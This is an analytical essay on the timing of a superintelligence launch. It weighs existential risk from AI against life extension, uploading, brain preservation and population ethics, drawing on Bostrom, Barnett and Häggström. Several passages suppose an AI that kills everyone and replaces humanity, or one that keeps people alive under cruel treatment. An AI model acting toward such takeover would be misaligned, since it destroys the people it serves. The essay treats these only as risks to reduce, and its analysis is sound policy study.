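His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from the official US value of a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In his main example, spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk over ten years, yet the best budget is nearly 16% of national income each year, even with no weight on future generations. When he varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, the best budget averaged about 8%, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was too small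 or too hard to reduce.

People who expect to live for centuries have more to lose, so they should generally want to spend more than this on safety. That includes those who favour speed, since safety spending can reduce the risk without delaying AI development.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the economy's "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do, will delay the large gains from AI. They could also bring the dangers forward, because someone with a powerful AI needs to break into only one virology laboratory to do enormous harm. A 70-year-old could therefore face the risk years before any cure arrives.

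### Whether seventy years are enough

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is full at about 70 years, so dying earlier is bad but living longer adds little. Anyone who holds this view should want a much safer launch of superintelligence. Suppose a 30-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching 70 without superintelligence. If reaching 70 is all that matters, even a perfect launch can only raise this to 100%, so the break-even risk is 20%. A 75-year-old would have almost nothing to gain or lose, unless superintelligence made their remaining years much better.

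Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and the loss of friends. They might feel differently about their eighties if they and their friends were healthy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less.

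The study is good evidence that people still want more life at 80, even when they are ill. It is weak evidence about whether someone would want to live to 800, because the patients were choosing between slightly different versions of one more year. Bostrom's argument about health and friends also can't rule out that people might have had enough of life after a few centuries. Nobody has lived long enough to find out, but a person could stop taking rejuvenation treatment, so the option of a long life would still be worth having.

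### What people say they want

Most Americans want to live somewhat longer than they can expect to, but not for centuries. In a September 2025 survey of 8,750 American adults, 29% wanted to reach at least 100, and the average desired age was 13 years above American life expectancy at birth, according to Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025). Good Faith Media's *Pew Study Examines Thoughts About Aging* (2025) adds that 7% wanted to live beyond 120. In an older Pew survey, 56% said they would not want treatments that let them live dramatically longer, though 68% thought most other people would want them.

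The answers change when people imagine being healthy. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports that 61% of 1,000 American adults would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, which is roughly what radical life extension offers. In the same survey, 64% would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline. These results support Bostrom's suspicion that people picture a nursing home when asked whether they want to live to 120.

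The survey results don't show that people would risk much for a longer life. After hearing that new life-extension treatments might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly. Nearly a fifth of those surveyed wouldn't give up anything for extra years.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people care about. It covers how long and how well they live, but they also care about things such as humanity's survival, which may matter more to them than living to 1,000. Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to tell people that their true preferences are the ones in the model, and he rejects paternalism that would accept a 95% risk of killing everyone for the sake of long lives. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

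Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for one another roughly cancel out, because old people may accept a delay in launching AI for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. That is reasonable for concern within families, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, because nobody has an opposite wish to balance it.

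The objection is weaker against people who have thought about living for 1,000 years and want to, but even they may have other aims. Suppose a transhumanist values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, and thinks humanity would survive without superintelligence. Their break-even risk is then about 49%, even if they value every year of their life equally.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

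Uploading, unlike rejuvenation, raises doubt about whether the person survives. If an upload is only a copy, the person whose brain was scanned is dead and gains nothing, and the upload is a new person with their memories.

On the biological view, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, a person is a living organism. An upload has no body or living brain, so uploading is death, however accurate the emulation. Someone who holds this view can still hope for rejuvenation, but has no selfish reason to want uploading.

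On the psychological view, people survive if their memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. The physical medium doesn't matter, so an accurate upload would be the same person. This view fits the common feeling that someone who has lost every memory and trait is in some sense gone, even if their body lives on.

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a case that challenges the psychological view. Suppose technicians could scan a woman's brain without harming her, and she goes home while her upload starts running in the laboratory. Most people would say that she is the person who went home, not the upload. If the scan had killed her, the upload would have been exactly the same, so it is hard to see how her death could have made it her.

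Some defenders of the psychological view answer that a person survives as whatever continues them most closely. The upload would then be her only if the original woman had died. This makes her survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which seems odd. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if someone in the future has her memories and character, she has what she should care about in survival, whether or not that person is strictly her. People who can accept this have much less to fear from uploading.

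Chalmers also considers gradual replacement, in which doctors might replace 1% of a man's brain each month with electronic parts that function the same way. The man stays awake, keeps his job and notices nothing. It seems implausible that he dies in any particular month, but after 100 months he is an upload. If he survived that, a faster replacement might not kill him either. The obvious objection is that many harmless steps can add up to a fatal change. Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind and has written that he would be happy to do it if he had the choice.

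But gradual replacement, the method that reassures philosophers most, is also the furthest from working. It would need devices that could take over from living neurons one at a time, whereas current plans involve slicing a dead brain. An upload would also have to be conscious, because on any of these views the person would gain nothing from one that only behaved as though it were.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 27% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives uploading, and about 54% thought that it is death. A transhumanist who is unsure can multiply the benefit by their credence in survival, meaning how likely they think it is that they would wake up as the upload. The table assumes that a successful launch leads to uploading but not rejuvenation, and that people live out their 40 years before the scan:

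| Credence in survival | Break-even risk if all years count equally | If γ is 0.5 | If a long life is worth at most twice as much as 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| 50% | 94% | 71% | 33% |
| 27% | 90% | 57% | 21% |
| 10% | 77% | 33% | 9% |
| 1% | 25% | 5% | 1% |

Even a strong doubt hardly matters if every year counts equally, but it can be decisive for someone who sees less value in a very long life. A person in the last column with a credence of 10% should refuse a launch that carries a 10% risk, unless they also hope for rejuvenation.

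Doubts about identity matter even more when someone decides whether to be scanned. A dying man who sees a 10% chance that the upload would be him might as well try, since he would lose perhaps a few days of life if it were not. A healthy 30-year-old could lose 50 years and should wait, especially if rejuvenation can keep them alive while the question remains unsettled.

### Outcomes worse than death

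An upload could also have a terrible life. Whoever controlled the computer could copy someone's mind, force the copies to work and restart any that refused. A government could punish a dissident for a thousand years. A thief could steal the backups that protect an upload against accidents. A badly made emulation might be in constant distress without being able to tell anyone. Death now ends even the worst suffering, but an upload might have no way to die.

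Bostrom's model can't represent any of this. He assumes that life after launch has a positive quality, so the worst outcome in the model is death, which counts as zero.

Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. In the remaining 80% of cases people live well for 1,400 years, except for some chance of a life worse than death. The table shows how large that chance must be before never launching becomes the better choice. It measures the bad life by how many good years would be needed to make up for it:

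| Good years needed to make up for the bad life | Chance that cancels the benefit if all good years count equally | If 1,400 good years are worth only twice as much as 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 39% | 1.6% |
| 14,000 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 140,000 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The second row could describe 1,400 years in which each year is ten times as bad as a normal year is good. The third row could describe equally intense suffering that lasts ten times as long. A chance of less than 1% of that outcome is enough to make the launch a bad bet.

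The last column is the most worrying for cautious people, who see a limit to how good a long life can be but may see none to how bad it can be. For them, a chance of one in several thousand of a very bad long life could outweigh everything they hope to gain. Someone who thinks the badness of suffering also has a limit, or that the ten-thousandth year of it adds less than the first, would get figures closer to those in the middle column.

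Nobody has a good estimate of how likely these outcomes are. Selling forced labour by uploads would make little sense if ordinary AI could do the same work more cheaply, but a cruel ruler wouldn't need a profit motive to mistreat them. If an upload is only a copy, the original person escapes the suffering but also misses the good life, so doubt about identity reduces both the expected harm and the expected benefit to that person without removing either. It would still be wrong to create a copy that suffers.

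The risk of a terrible life favours a later launch only if people use the extra time to prevent such outcomes, for instance by giving uploads legal rights and a reliable way to end their own lives. Research that makes AI less likely to kill people could increase this risk if some launches that would have killed everyone instead left them alive under an AI that treated them badly. Someone who fears this more than death has reason to consider how a safety method affects the survivors as well as how many people it saves. They could also refuse uploading and hope for rejuvenation, though a sufficiently powerful AI or government might scan them anyway.

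## Surviving a delay: earlier therapies and brain preservation

The case for an early launch assumes that anyone who dies before it permanently loses the chance of a much longer life. Fewer people would lose that chance if medicine kept them alive through a long delay, or if preserved brains let them come back after it. People who hope to live for centuries could then accept more years of safety research.

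### If therapies come first

Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. He writes that it might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because the wait would cause no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. His arithmetic is right, since five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it produce as many deaths as 9.5 years at the present rate.

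Whether 50 years is the best wait depends on how quickly AI becomes safer. With a 50% risk today, his timing formula gives a best wait of 53 years if the risk falls by 5% a year and 32 years if it falls by 10%. Without the therapy, the best wait is about nine years in both cases.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a therapy is. When a defender of the paper pointed out that Bostrom does model a falling death rate, DaystarEld replied that he shows what would follow from the fall and then moves on. The tables in which an immediate launch is best therefore rest on the unstated assumption that this fall has almost no chance of happening. DaystarEld thinks the paper is written from the point of view of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family" rather than that of everyone now alive.

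The figures below add the missing probability and are an original calculation, not Bostrom's. They assume a 50% risk today, 10% safety progress a year, Bostrom's constant death rate, and a therapy that may arrive in five years and cut that rate by 90%. They also assume that people must fix the launch date now, before they know whether the therapy will work.

| Chance that the therapy arrives | Best wait |
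|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years |
| 10% | 10.2 years |
| 25% | 11.7 years |
| 50% | 15.3 years |
| 75% | 21.2 years |
| 90% | 26.9 years |
| 100% | 32.3 years |

A small chance of success hardly matters, and given the state of longevity trials, even a 10% chance within five years looks optimistic. Nobody would need to fix the launch date in advance, because people could wait five years, then launch after 9.4 years if the therapy had failed and after 32 if it had worked.

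DaystarEld asks about the next 20 to 40 years, when success is much more likely, but many people would die during a delay that long. With Bostrom's death rate, even a therapy that was certain to arrive isn't worth waiting for if it is more than about 16 years away. With the more realistic death rate, which starts low and rises, the limit is about 20 years. DaystarEld is right that the paper lacks an important number, but for the average person that number matters only if the therapy is fairly close. It matters more to a 20-year-old, whose best wait is 25 to 30 years anyway, so a therapy that arrived in 2050 would reach them before their preferred launch date.

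A therapy much weaker than the one in Bostrom's example would also help. If medicine halved the death rate in five years, the best wait would be about 15 years. The adult death rate roughly doubles every eight years of age, so halving it would give adults the death rate of people eight years younger.

Bostrom doubts that medicine will bring a sudden fall in deaths around the time superintelligence becomes possible, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden rise is more likely, since AI short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. In that case, a long pause just before launch would be more dangerous than it looks.

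Bostrom also tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year as soon as the AI is ready. If people only wanted more years of life, a launch would then offer them nothing, so they should never accept any risk for it. But in his fuller model, the best pauses get longer but not dramatically longer, because people are impatient and expect life after launch to be better as well as longer. The pauses become much longer if he halves the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% and the initial risk is high. With so few deaths, the case for launching depends on how much better life would be, which is harder to estimate than how many people die each year.

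### Exempting longevity research from a pause

Some supporters of a pause on AI suggest exempting longevity research. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much the exemption would weaken the pause and how much support it would gain. Suppose a full pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30%, while a pause with the exemption would cut it only to 35%. If the full pause has a 20% chance of becoming law, it reduces the risk by four percentage points on average. The weaker pause reduces the risk more if its chance of becoming law is above about 27%, even before counting anyone the medical research saves.

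A narrow exemption would be easier to police. Regulators could allow programs trained only on molecules or medical scans and set a limit on computing power. They would still have to watch for programs that could design viruses. If they also allowed general agents that run whole laboratories, the exemption would cover much of what the pause was supposed to stop. Trials take longer than drug design, so a government that wanted to keep its citizens alive through a pause might do more good by paying for large trials of ageing treatments, which need no exemption.

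Bostrom, by contrast, says that if AI short of superintelligence can speed up longevity medicine, this is another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. A late pause would give researchers better tools, but it would also let developers get closer to a dangerous system before they stopped. The exemption is the safer choice for people who doubt that companies would stop when the time came.

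Some supporters of longevity research also expect it to make decision-makers more patient. In Bostrom's formula, someone with 20 years left to live should wait about four years if the risk from AI is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If a therapy raised that person's remaining lifespan to 40 years, the best wait would be more than nine years.

The prospect of a longevity therapy would make people less eager to rush AI only if they expected the therapy to come from ordinary medicine. Someone who never hoped to live past 90 but became convinced that AI could cure ageing would have a new reason to hurry. The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly middle-aged, so a year's delay adds little to their risk of dying. If they are hurrying mainly for money or power, a longevity drug won't slow them down.

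### How to preserve a brain

Brain preservation could help people who die before any therapy arrives. It depends on the brain storing long-term memories in its structure rather than in continuous electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* describes heart operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities largely intact. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) reports that roundworms still showed learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, and nobody has repeated it independently. A worm's nervous system is also far simpler than a person's.

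In his 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*, the physics teacher Robert Ettinger promoted the idea of preserving people, as Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* recounts. Traditional cryonics replaces much of the brain's water with chemicals that prevent ice, then cools the brain until it becomes a glass-like solid. The chemicals draw water out of the cells, so the brain shrinks badly.

In early 2026 the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his colleagues released a study that included a human brain preserved in this way. It belonged to Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing who had wanted to be part of the work, according to The Alcor Podcast. Coles's brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his death, and another three hours passed before the team began to pump in the chemicals. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reports that after four years in liquid nitrogen, samples were severely shrunken but showed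 no obvious ice damage, and some synapses were still visible. This is better than critics of cryonics might have expected after such a bad start. But an upload would require following the synapses' connections through shrunken tissue, which is much harder than seeing them.

In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians first pump in a fixative such as glutaraldehyde, which bonds the brain's proteins together and stops decay within minutes. They can then add the antifreeze slowly enough to avoid crushing the cells. A simpler method, fluid preservation, also uses a fixative but stores the brain in liquid without freezing it. Fixed tissue can't simply be warmed up and restarted, so uploading seems the most plausible way to revive someone preserved by either method.

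The best evidence for the method comes from a competition. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (Song, 2026) describes how the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth tested a rabbit brain and a pig brain that Aurelia Song had preserved. He watched the work for three days and sealed the samples whenever he left them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres, fine enough to follow synapses about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and a second neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and awarded Song the prize. They could check only small samples because nobody can yet image a whole brain of that size in such detail.

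Song had preserved those animals under anaesthesia, before their hearts stopped. The law doesn't allow this for people, so a team has to wait until a doctor declares death. Song once began work on a man 90 minutes after he died and considers the result the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. But Hayworth judged that nobody could trace its connections, and the chemicals had failed to reach some regions.

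Her company, Nectome, spent years adapting the method and concluded that the procedure must start within 12 minutes of death. In March 2026 it released results from pigs preserved after death, in which the wiring again appears traceable. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports a limit of about 14 minutes and clear damage after delays of nearly 18 minutes.

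In a separate demonstration, Song preserved a rat's brain in front of Andrew Critch, an investor. She kept half of it at −32°C and the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight. Critch chose slices at random, had a university laboratory image them, and concluded after consulting neuroscientists that both halves were traceable. This suggests that a power cut would not ruin a preserved brain. Nectome's claims about people still need testing by someone without a commercial interest in the results.

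Nectome began selling preservations in advance in 2026. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026) describes a planned service in Oregon, where terminally ill clients would take medication to end their lives and a team would begin preservation as soon as a doctor declared death. One potential customer gives the price as $100,000. The service can't help anyone who dies suddenly. American laws on assisted dying require patients to be mentally capable, which would exclude people with advanced dementia, who would have lost many of their memories to the disease by then. Even in Oregon, only about one in a hundred deaths is assisted.

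### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Good images show that the structure is still there, but not that it contains the person's memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved with the fixative method would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%. The median was 40% for an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the living brain's activity.

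Respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustered around 10% and 75% and few near the median. Specialists in memory storage gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the other neuroscientists, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others responded to the invitation, which mentioned memory but not preservation. McKenzie admits in *How likely is brain preservation to work* that such estimates have been one of the field's "most hand-wavy aspects".

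Doctors were more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians about a patient preserved within minutes, whose brain appeared intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate of the probability that enough information remained for a possible revival was 25.5%. About 44% thought that, for patients who had chosen assisted dying, it should be legal to begin preservation once they were unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% disagreed. Such a law would allow preservation under conditions much closer to those of the prize-winning experiments.

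Both surveys asked about ideal cases. A buyer also has to die in a suitable way, the storage has to last, and someone has to be able and willing to revive them. If these have chances of 60%, 90% and 80%, and the neuroscientists' 40% estimate is right, the buyer's overall chance of revival after a good launch is about 17%. Anyone who doubts that an upload would be them should lower this figure further.

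### Adding preservation to the timing model

Bostrom's timing model leaves preservation out, and the calculation below is original. Let q be the chance that someone who dies before launch comes back after a launch that goes well. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The best launch date is the one that maximises

(1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × (e^(−m₀t) + q(1 − e^(−m₀t)))

The first bracket is the chance that the launch goes well. The second is the chance that a person is still alive at launch, plus the chance that they have died but can be revived. The formula counts only the chance of reaching the long life and ignores the years before launch, so without preservation the best wait is 9.1 years instead of 9.4. The table again assumes a 50% risk today and 10% safety progress:

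| Chance of revival (q) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1 years | 19% | 64% |
| 10% | 10.1 years | 17% | 66% |
| 25% | 12.0 years | 14% | 69% |
| 50% | 16.7 years | 8.6% | 76% |
| 90% | 37 years | 1.0% | 93% |

Brain preservation lengthens the best wait before launch because people who die during the wait might still be revived. If preservation has a 17% chance of working, the estimate for a well-prepared buyer, the best wait is 11 years, about two years longer than without preservation. A 50% chance would nearly double the wait, but most of the neuroscientists' and doctors' answers support lower odds.

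With the more realistic death rate, a 50% chance of revival lengthens the average person's best wait from about 14 years to about 20. Using approximate American death rates, a 70-year-old's best wait rises from six or seven years to eight with a 25% chance of revival, and to ten with a 50% chance. Even then, it is shorter than a 20-year-old's.

One of Bostrom's readers called it absurd to recommend an immediate launch at a 50% risk and 1% safety progress if a superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds. Under the formula, launching at once is still best unless the chance of revival is above one half. Waiting is then better, but the wait has to last for centuries because the risk falls so slowly. The reader's conclusion therefore depends on very reliable revival and very durable storage.

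### What the model takes for granted

A preserved brain has to survive until launch. Cryonics organisations have failed at this before, including one in California that let bodies thaw in the 1970s. If each preserved brain has a 1% chance of being lost every year, the best wait in the 50% case falls from 16.7 years to 15, so the risk hardly matters over a delay of that length. Over a century, almost two-thirds of the brains would be lost. That could easily matter if governments halted AI, since the median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125.

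Preservation also gives no protection against an AI catastrophe, the danger that the delay is meant to reduce. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to look after the brains, and the superintelligence would have little reason to revive anyone. The formula accounts for this by multiplying the chance of revival by the chance that the launch goes well. A transhumanist who has paid for preservation as insurance against cancer and old age therefore still needs AI to be safe.

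People in storage have the strongest interest in delay. Old age can't harm them, so their only ordinary danger is that the storage fails. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, they should want the risk of catastrophe to fall to about 9% before launch. If that risk starts at 50%, the fall takes about 17 years, whatever age they were when they died.

### Why preservation changes little for most people

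According to the doctors' survey, only several hundred people are in storage worldwide and thousands more have signed up, while about 62 million people die each year. Averaged over the world's population, someone who dies before launch therefore has an almost zero chance of being revived. Even if 1% of people arranged preservation and half of them could be revived, the delay that is best for the average person would lengthen by less than three weeks.

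Lengthening the delay by a year would require an average revival chance of about 10% among everyone who dies. If preservation works 40% of the time, a quarter of them would have to be preserved, or about 15 million people a year. That would cost about $1.5 trillion a year at $100,000 each, or less than $80 billion at $5,000 each. Rich countries could afford the lower figure, but many people would refuse preservation at any price.

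Bostrom agrees that with better cryonics or longevity medicine, a longer delay would be best for people alive today. He thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that present methods preserve people successfully and have done so for decades, yet hardly anyone uses them. He suggests that this is because people dislike the thought of leaving their society and waking up in another. If he is right, making the procedure cheaper won't be enough to make it common.

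Some supporters of faster AI go further and argue that cheap preservation would barely change the overall answer, because they can't persuade billions of people to sign up, and even those who did would still grow old, fall ill and die. A cure for ageing would spare them that. This is a good reason not to treat preservation as a substitute for medicine, but a weak reason for an individual to ignore it. A 75-year-old who wants to see the year 2500 can arrange preservation without anyone else's agreement, and would then lose less by supporting a somewhat longer delay.

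Another of Bostrom's readers pointed out that his argument for gambling on superintelligence works even better for cryonics. A dying person who chooses cryonics makes much the same bet, accepting a large chance that preservation will fail in return for a small chance of centuries of life. If preservation fails, they lose money and perhaps a few weeks of life, but nobody else dies.

By one rough estimate from the debate over AI timing, very cheap brain preservation might save a life for about a twentieth of today's cost. If so, even a donor who wanted AI as soon as possible might do more good by funding preservation research than by trying to speed up AI. The estimate depends on revival working, which nobody has shown, but researchers could soon test part of that assumption by trying to read a known memory from a preserved animal brain.

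## Whose interests count

A 70-year-old who thinks only of herself should want superintelligence sooner than one who also thinks of her grandson, and both should want it sooner than someone thinking of people born in ten thousand years. The table compares how long each should want to wait before launch if launching today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, safety improves by 10% a year and treatment begins at launch. It uses approximate American death rates for the family and the more realistic, rising death rate for the world. The last three rows also assume a 0.1% annual chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity.

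| Whose interests count | Best wait |
|---|---|
| A 70-year-old woman alone | 6 or 7 years |
| The same woman, if her daughter of 45 and grandson of 20 each matter half as much to her as she does | 10 years |
| Everyone now alive, equally | 14 or 15 years |
| Everyone now alive and humanity's future, with equal weight | 19 years |
| Humanity's future alone | 38 years |
| The future of humans or AI minds, if an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one | 16 years |

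The wait gets longer as more interests are counted, but shortens again once AI minds are included. The rows for the family, the equal weighting and AI minds are this report's own calculations.

### Two ways of counting people

If a drug gave everyone alive another 100 healthy years but left them unable to have children, and nobody minded, then on the person-affecting view people should take it. More than eight billion people would gain, and nobody would lose, because the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist to miss anything. On the impersonal view, the drug would be a disaster. It would add about 820 billion years of life, but if humanity would otherwise have continued at its present size for just 10,000 years, it would prevent about 82 trillion.

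Someone who holds the person-affecting view can still be altruistic, and could give a kidney to a stranger or spend their life fighting malaria. But the view gives almost no weight to anyone not yet conceived, even though people will be born in the next century whatever we do. This is because a large decision changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. A ten-year pause on AI would change millions of people's jobs and movements, so before long most newborn babies would be different individuals from those who would have been born without it.

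The two views also differ on how much worse it is if the last survivors die too. Parfit asked people to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Today the first would leave about 82 million people alive. If only the people who die count, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was far worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

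### Astronomical waste

The classic impersonal argument about the speed of technology is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. Bostrom estimates that advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^29 possible lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind, he repeats the calculation for biological humans only, at ten billion per star, and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

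He concludes that reducing risk matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up only about 1% of the first billion. Lowering the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause on AI would use up about one hundred-millionth of the future, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible whoever has it, should accept it. The 620 million people who would die during those ten years hardly affect the total, even if each of them missed out on 1,400 years of life.

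Total utilitarians still shouldn't want to wait forever, because other things could destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, such as those from synthetic biology. Delaying it therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the others. He recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which a transhumanist of any age could accept.

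The 2003 paper briefly considers the person-affecting view near its end. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy a settled universe, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. Bostrom calls this a very large disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian need not devote their whole life to preventing it. He then argues that it would be unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough such as life extension within our lifetimes below about 1%. If people could go on benefiting from vastly longer lives and greater mental powers, even a 1% chance would be worth an enormous amount to them. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore care about speed as well as safety, because people who die of old age before the benefits arrive would not gain from humanity's survival.

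### What changed by 2026

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly puts numbers on that section of the 2003 paper, so it is less of a reversal than it looks, but it is about different people. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom told readers to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future and treated those now alive as a complication. In the 2026 paper, he considers only those now alive and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. He warns in a note on the online version that this analysis "might never get done".

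Häggström finds this infuriating because he thinks the stated restriction lets Bostrom recommend something reckless and then disown it as merely the result of a calculation. He also thinks a philosopher is responsible for which half of a question he publishes first, especially if superintelligence might kill everyone before he publishes the other half.

Working out what one moral view implies is normal in philosophy, and the paper's subtitle says that it is about existing people. Bostrom has compared the view to one member of a "moral parliament", in which several theories each get some votes. But his best-known comparison, of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition, works only if the patient is a person. Humanity doesn't have a fatal condition, or at least not one likely to kill it this century, so on the impersonal view it is more like a healthy young adult whom a surgeon is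 urging to have a risky operation.

Someone unsure which view is right can give weight to both. The best wait in the opening example is 19 years if humanity's future counts for as much as the long lives of everyone now alive, and about 29 years if it counts for nine times as much. Even a modest concern for the future adds several years to the delay.

### If AI replaced people

Barnett thinks the argument from astronomical waste doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without intelligent life, and then nobody would ever settle the galaxies. An AI that killed everyone could go on to build its own civilisation and spread through space, so the future would still have inhabitants, though not human ones. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not mean the loss of 10^23 or 10^38 future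 lives.

If Barnett is right, eight billion lives are at stake on one side and the lives that AI could save or improve on the other. These are similar in size, so the case for caution can't rest on an astronomical number of lives. Barnett adds that people who still see extinction as uniquely terrible are valuing the human species as a category, which he considers a prejudice. Every generation dies and leaves the world to others who didn't exist before, and he asks why it should matter so much if the next ones are made of silicon.

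One answer is that AI minds might not be conscious. A galaxy full of factories and research stations would be worth nothing to anyone if nobody was there to experience it. Bostrom calls such a world "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that this answer assumes, without justification, that only biological brains can produce experiences that matter. The answer is especially hard for transhumanists who hope to be uploaded to give, because they already expect a computer to support a conscious mind. They could still doubt that a machine designed without copying a brain would be conscious, but they can't rule out consciousness just because the machine runs on chips.

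AI minds might also be conscious but pursue worthless ends, as in the standard example of a superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett says we should suspend judgement because we have no evidence about whether AI goals would be better or worse than human ones. But the argument is about an AI that has just killed eight billion people against their wishes. That would be some evidence about its goals, and such an AI probably doesn't care much about the well-being of others. It might still create many happy minds by accident or because they were useful to it, but that seems unlikely.

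The successors would also have to be almost as valuable as humans to remove the impersonal case for delay. If an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as a human one, the best wait for the sake of the future falls only from 38 years to 31. At 90% it is 16 years, and launching at once is best only above about 98%. Someone who is unsure can average the possibilities, so equal chances that AI minds are worth nothing or as much as humans also give a 31-year wait. Barnett could reply that AI minds might also be worth far more than human ones, which would raise the average, but that possibility seems a strange reason to risk everyone's life.

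The last reply is that people may reasonably care about humanity itself. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without believing that English speakers matter less, and someone can likewise want there to be human beings in a thousand years without thinking that AI minds have no moral worth. Barnett is right that this isn't impartial utilitarianism, but few people are impartial utilitarians. The wish also counts on some versions of the person-affecting view, because billions of people now alive have plans for their children, their countries and their religions that extinction would destroy.

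It is harder to say how strongly people hold this wish. In a study by Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, most participants didn't judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. Many more did when told how good a long future could be.

### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett also objects that any argument about distant generations relies on speculative benefits. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years. Almost nobody would accept a government's argument for a devastating war now because it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. He thinks delaying AI definitely harms living people for benefits that are just as speculative. He would want proof that the delay puts the world on a permanently better path, rather than only postponing a transition that will happen anyway.

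Although the distant future is hard to predict, preventing human extinction would have a predictable effect on it. Nobody can say what a Nigerian city will look like in the year 3000, but if everyone dies in 2035, it will have no human inhabitants.

His demand for a lasting effect is more reasonable. A ten-year pause helps future generations only if people launch a safer system at the end of it. If they would launch the same system in 2046 as in 2036, the pause has added ten years of human life and done nothing for the far future. And if AI successors might be as good as human ones, we would have to compare two civilisations millions of years from now, a forecast nobody can make. People who accept Barnett's doubts should give less weight to the distant future, but they would still have their own lives to consider. On the earlier figures for everyone alive, a 15% risk justifies some delay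 if safety improves by more than about 4% a year.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Even people who count only the living have to choose between groups. The old and the sick have less time to wait, as the formula for individual ages showed. Bostrom adds the poor and the miserable, who have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it brings abundance as well as health.

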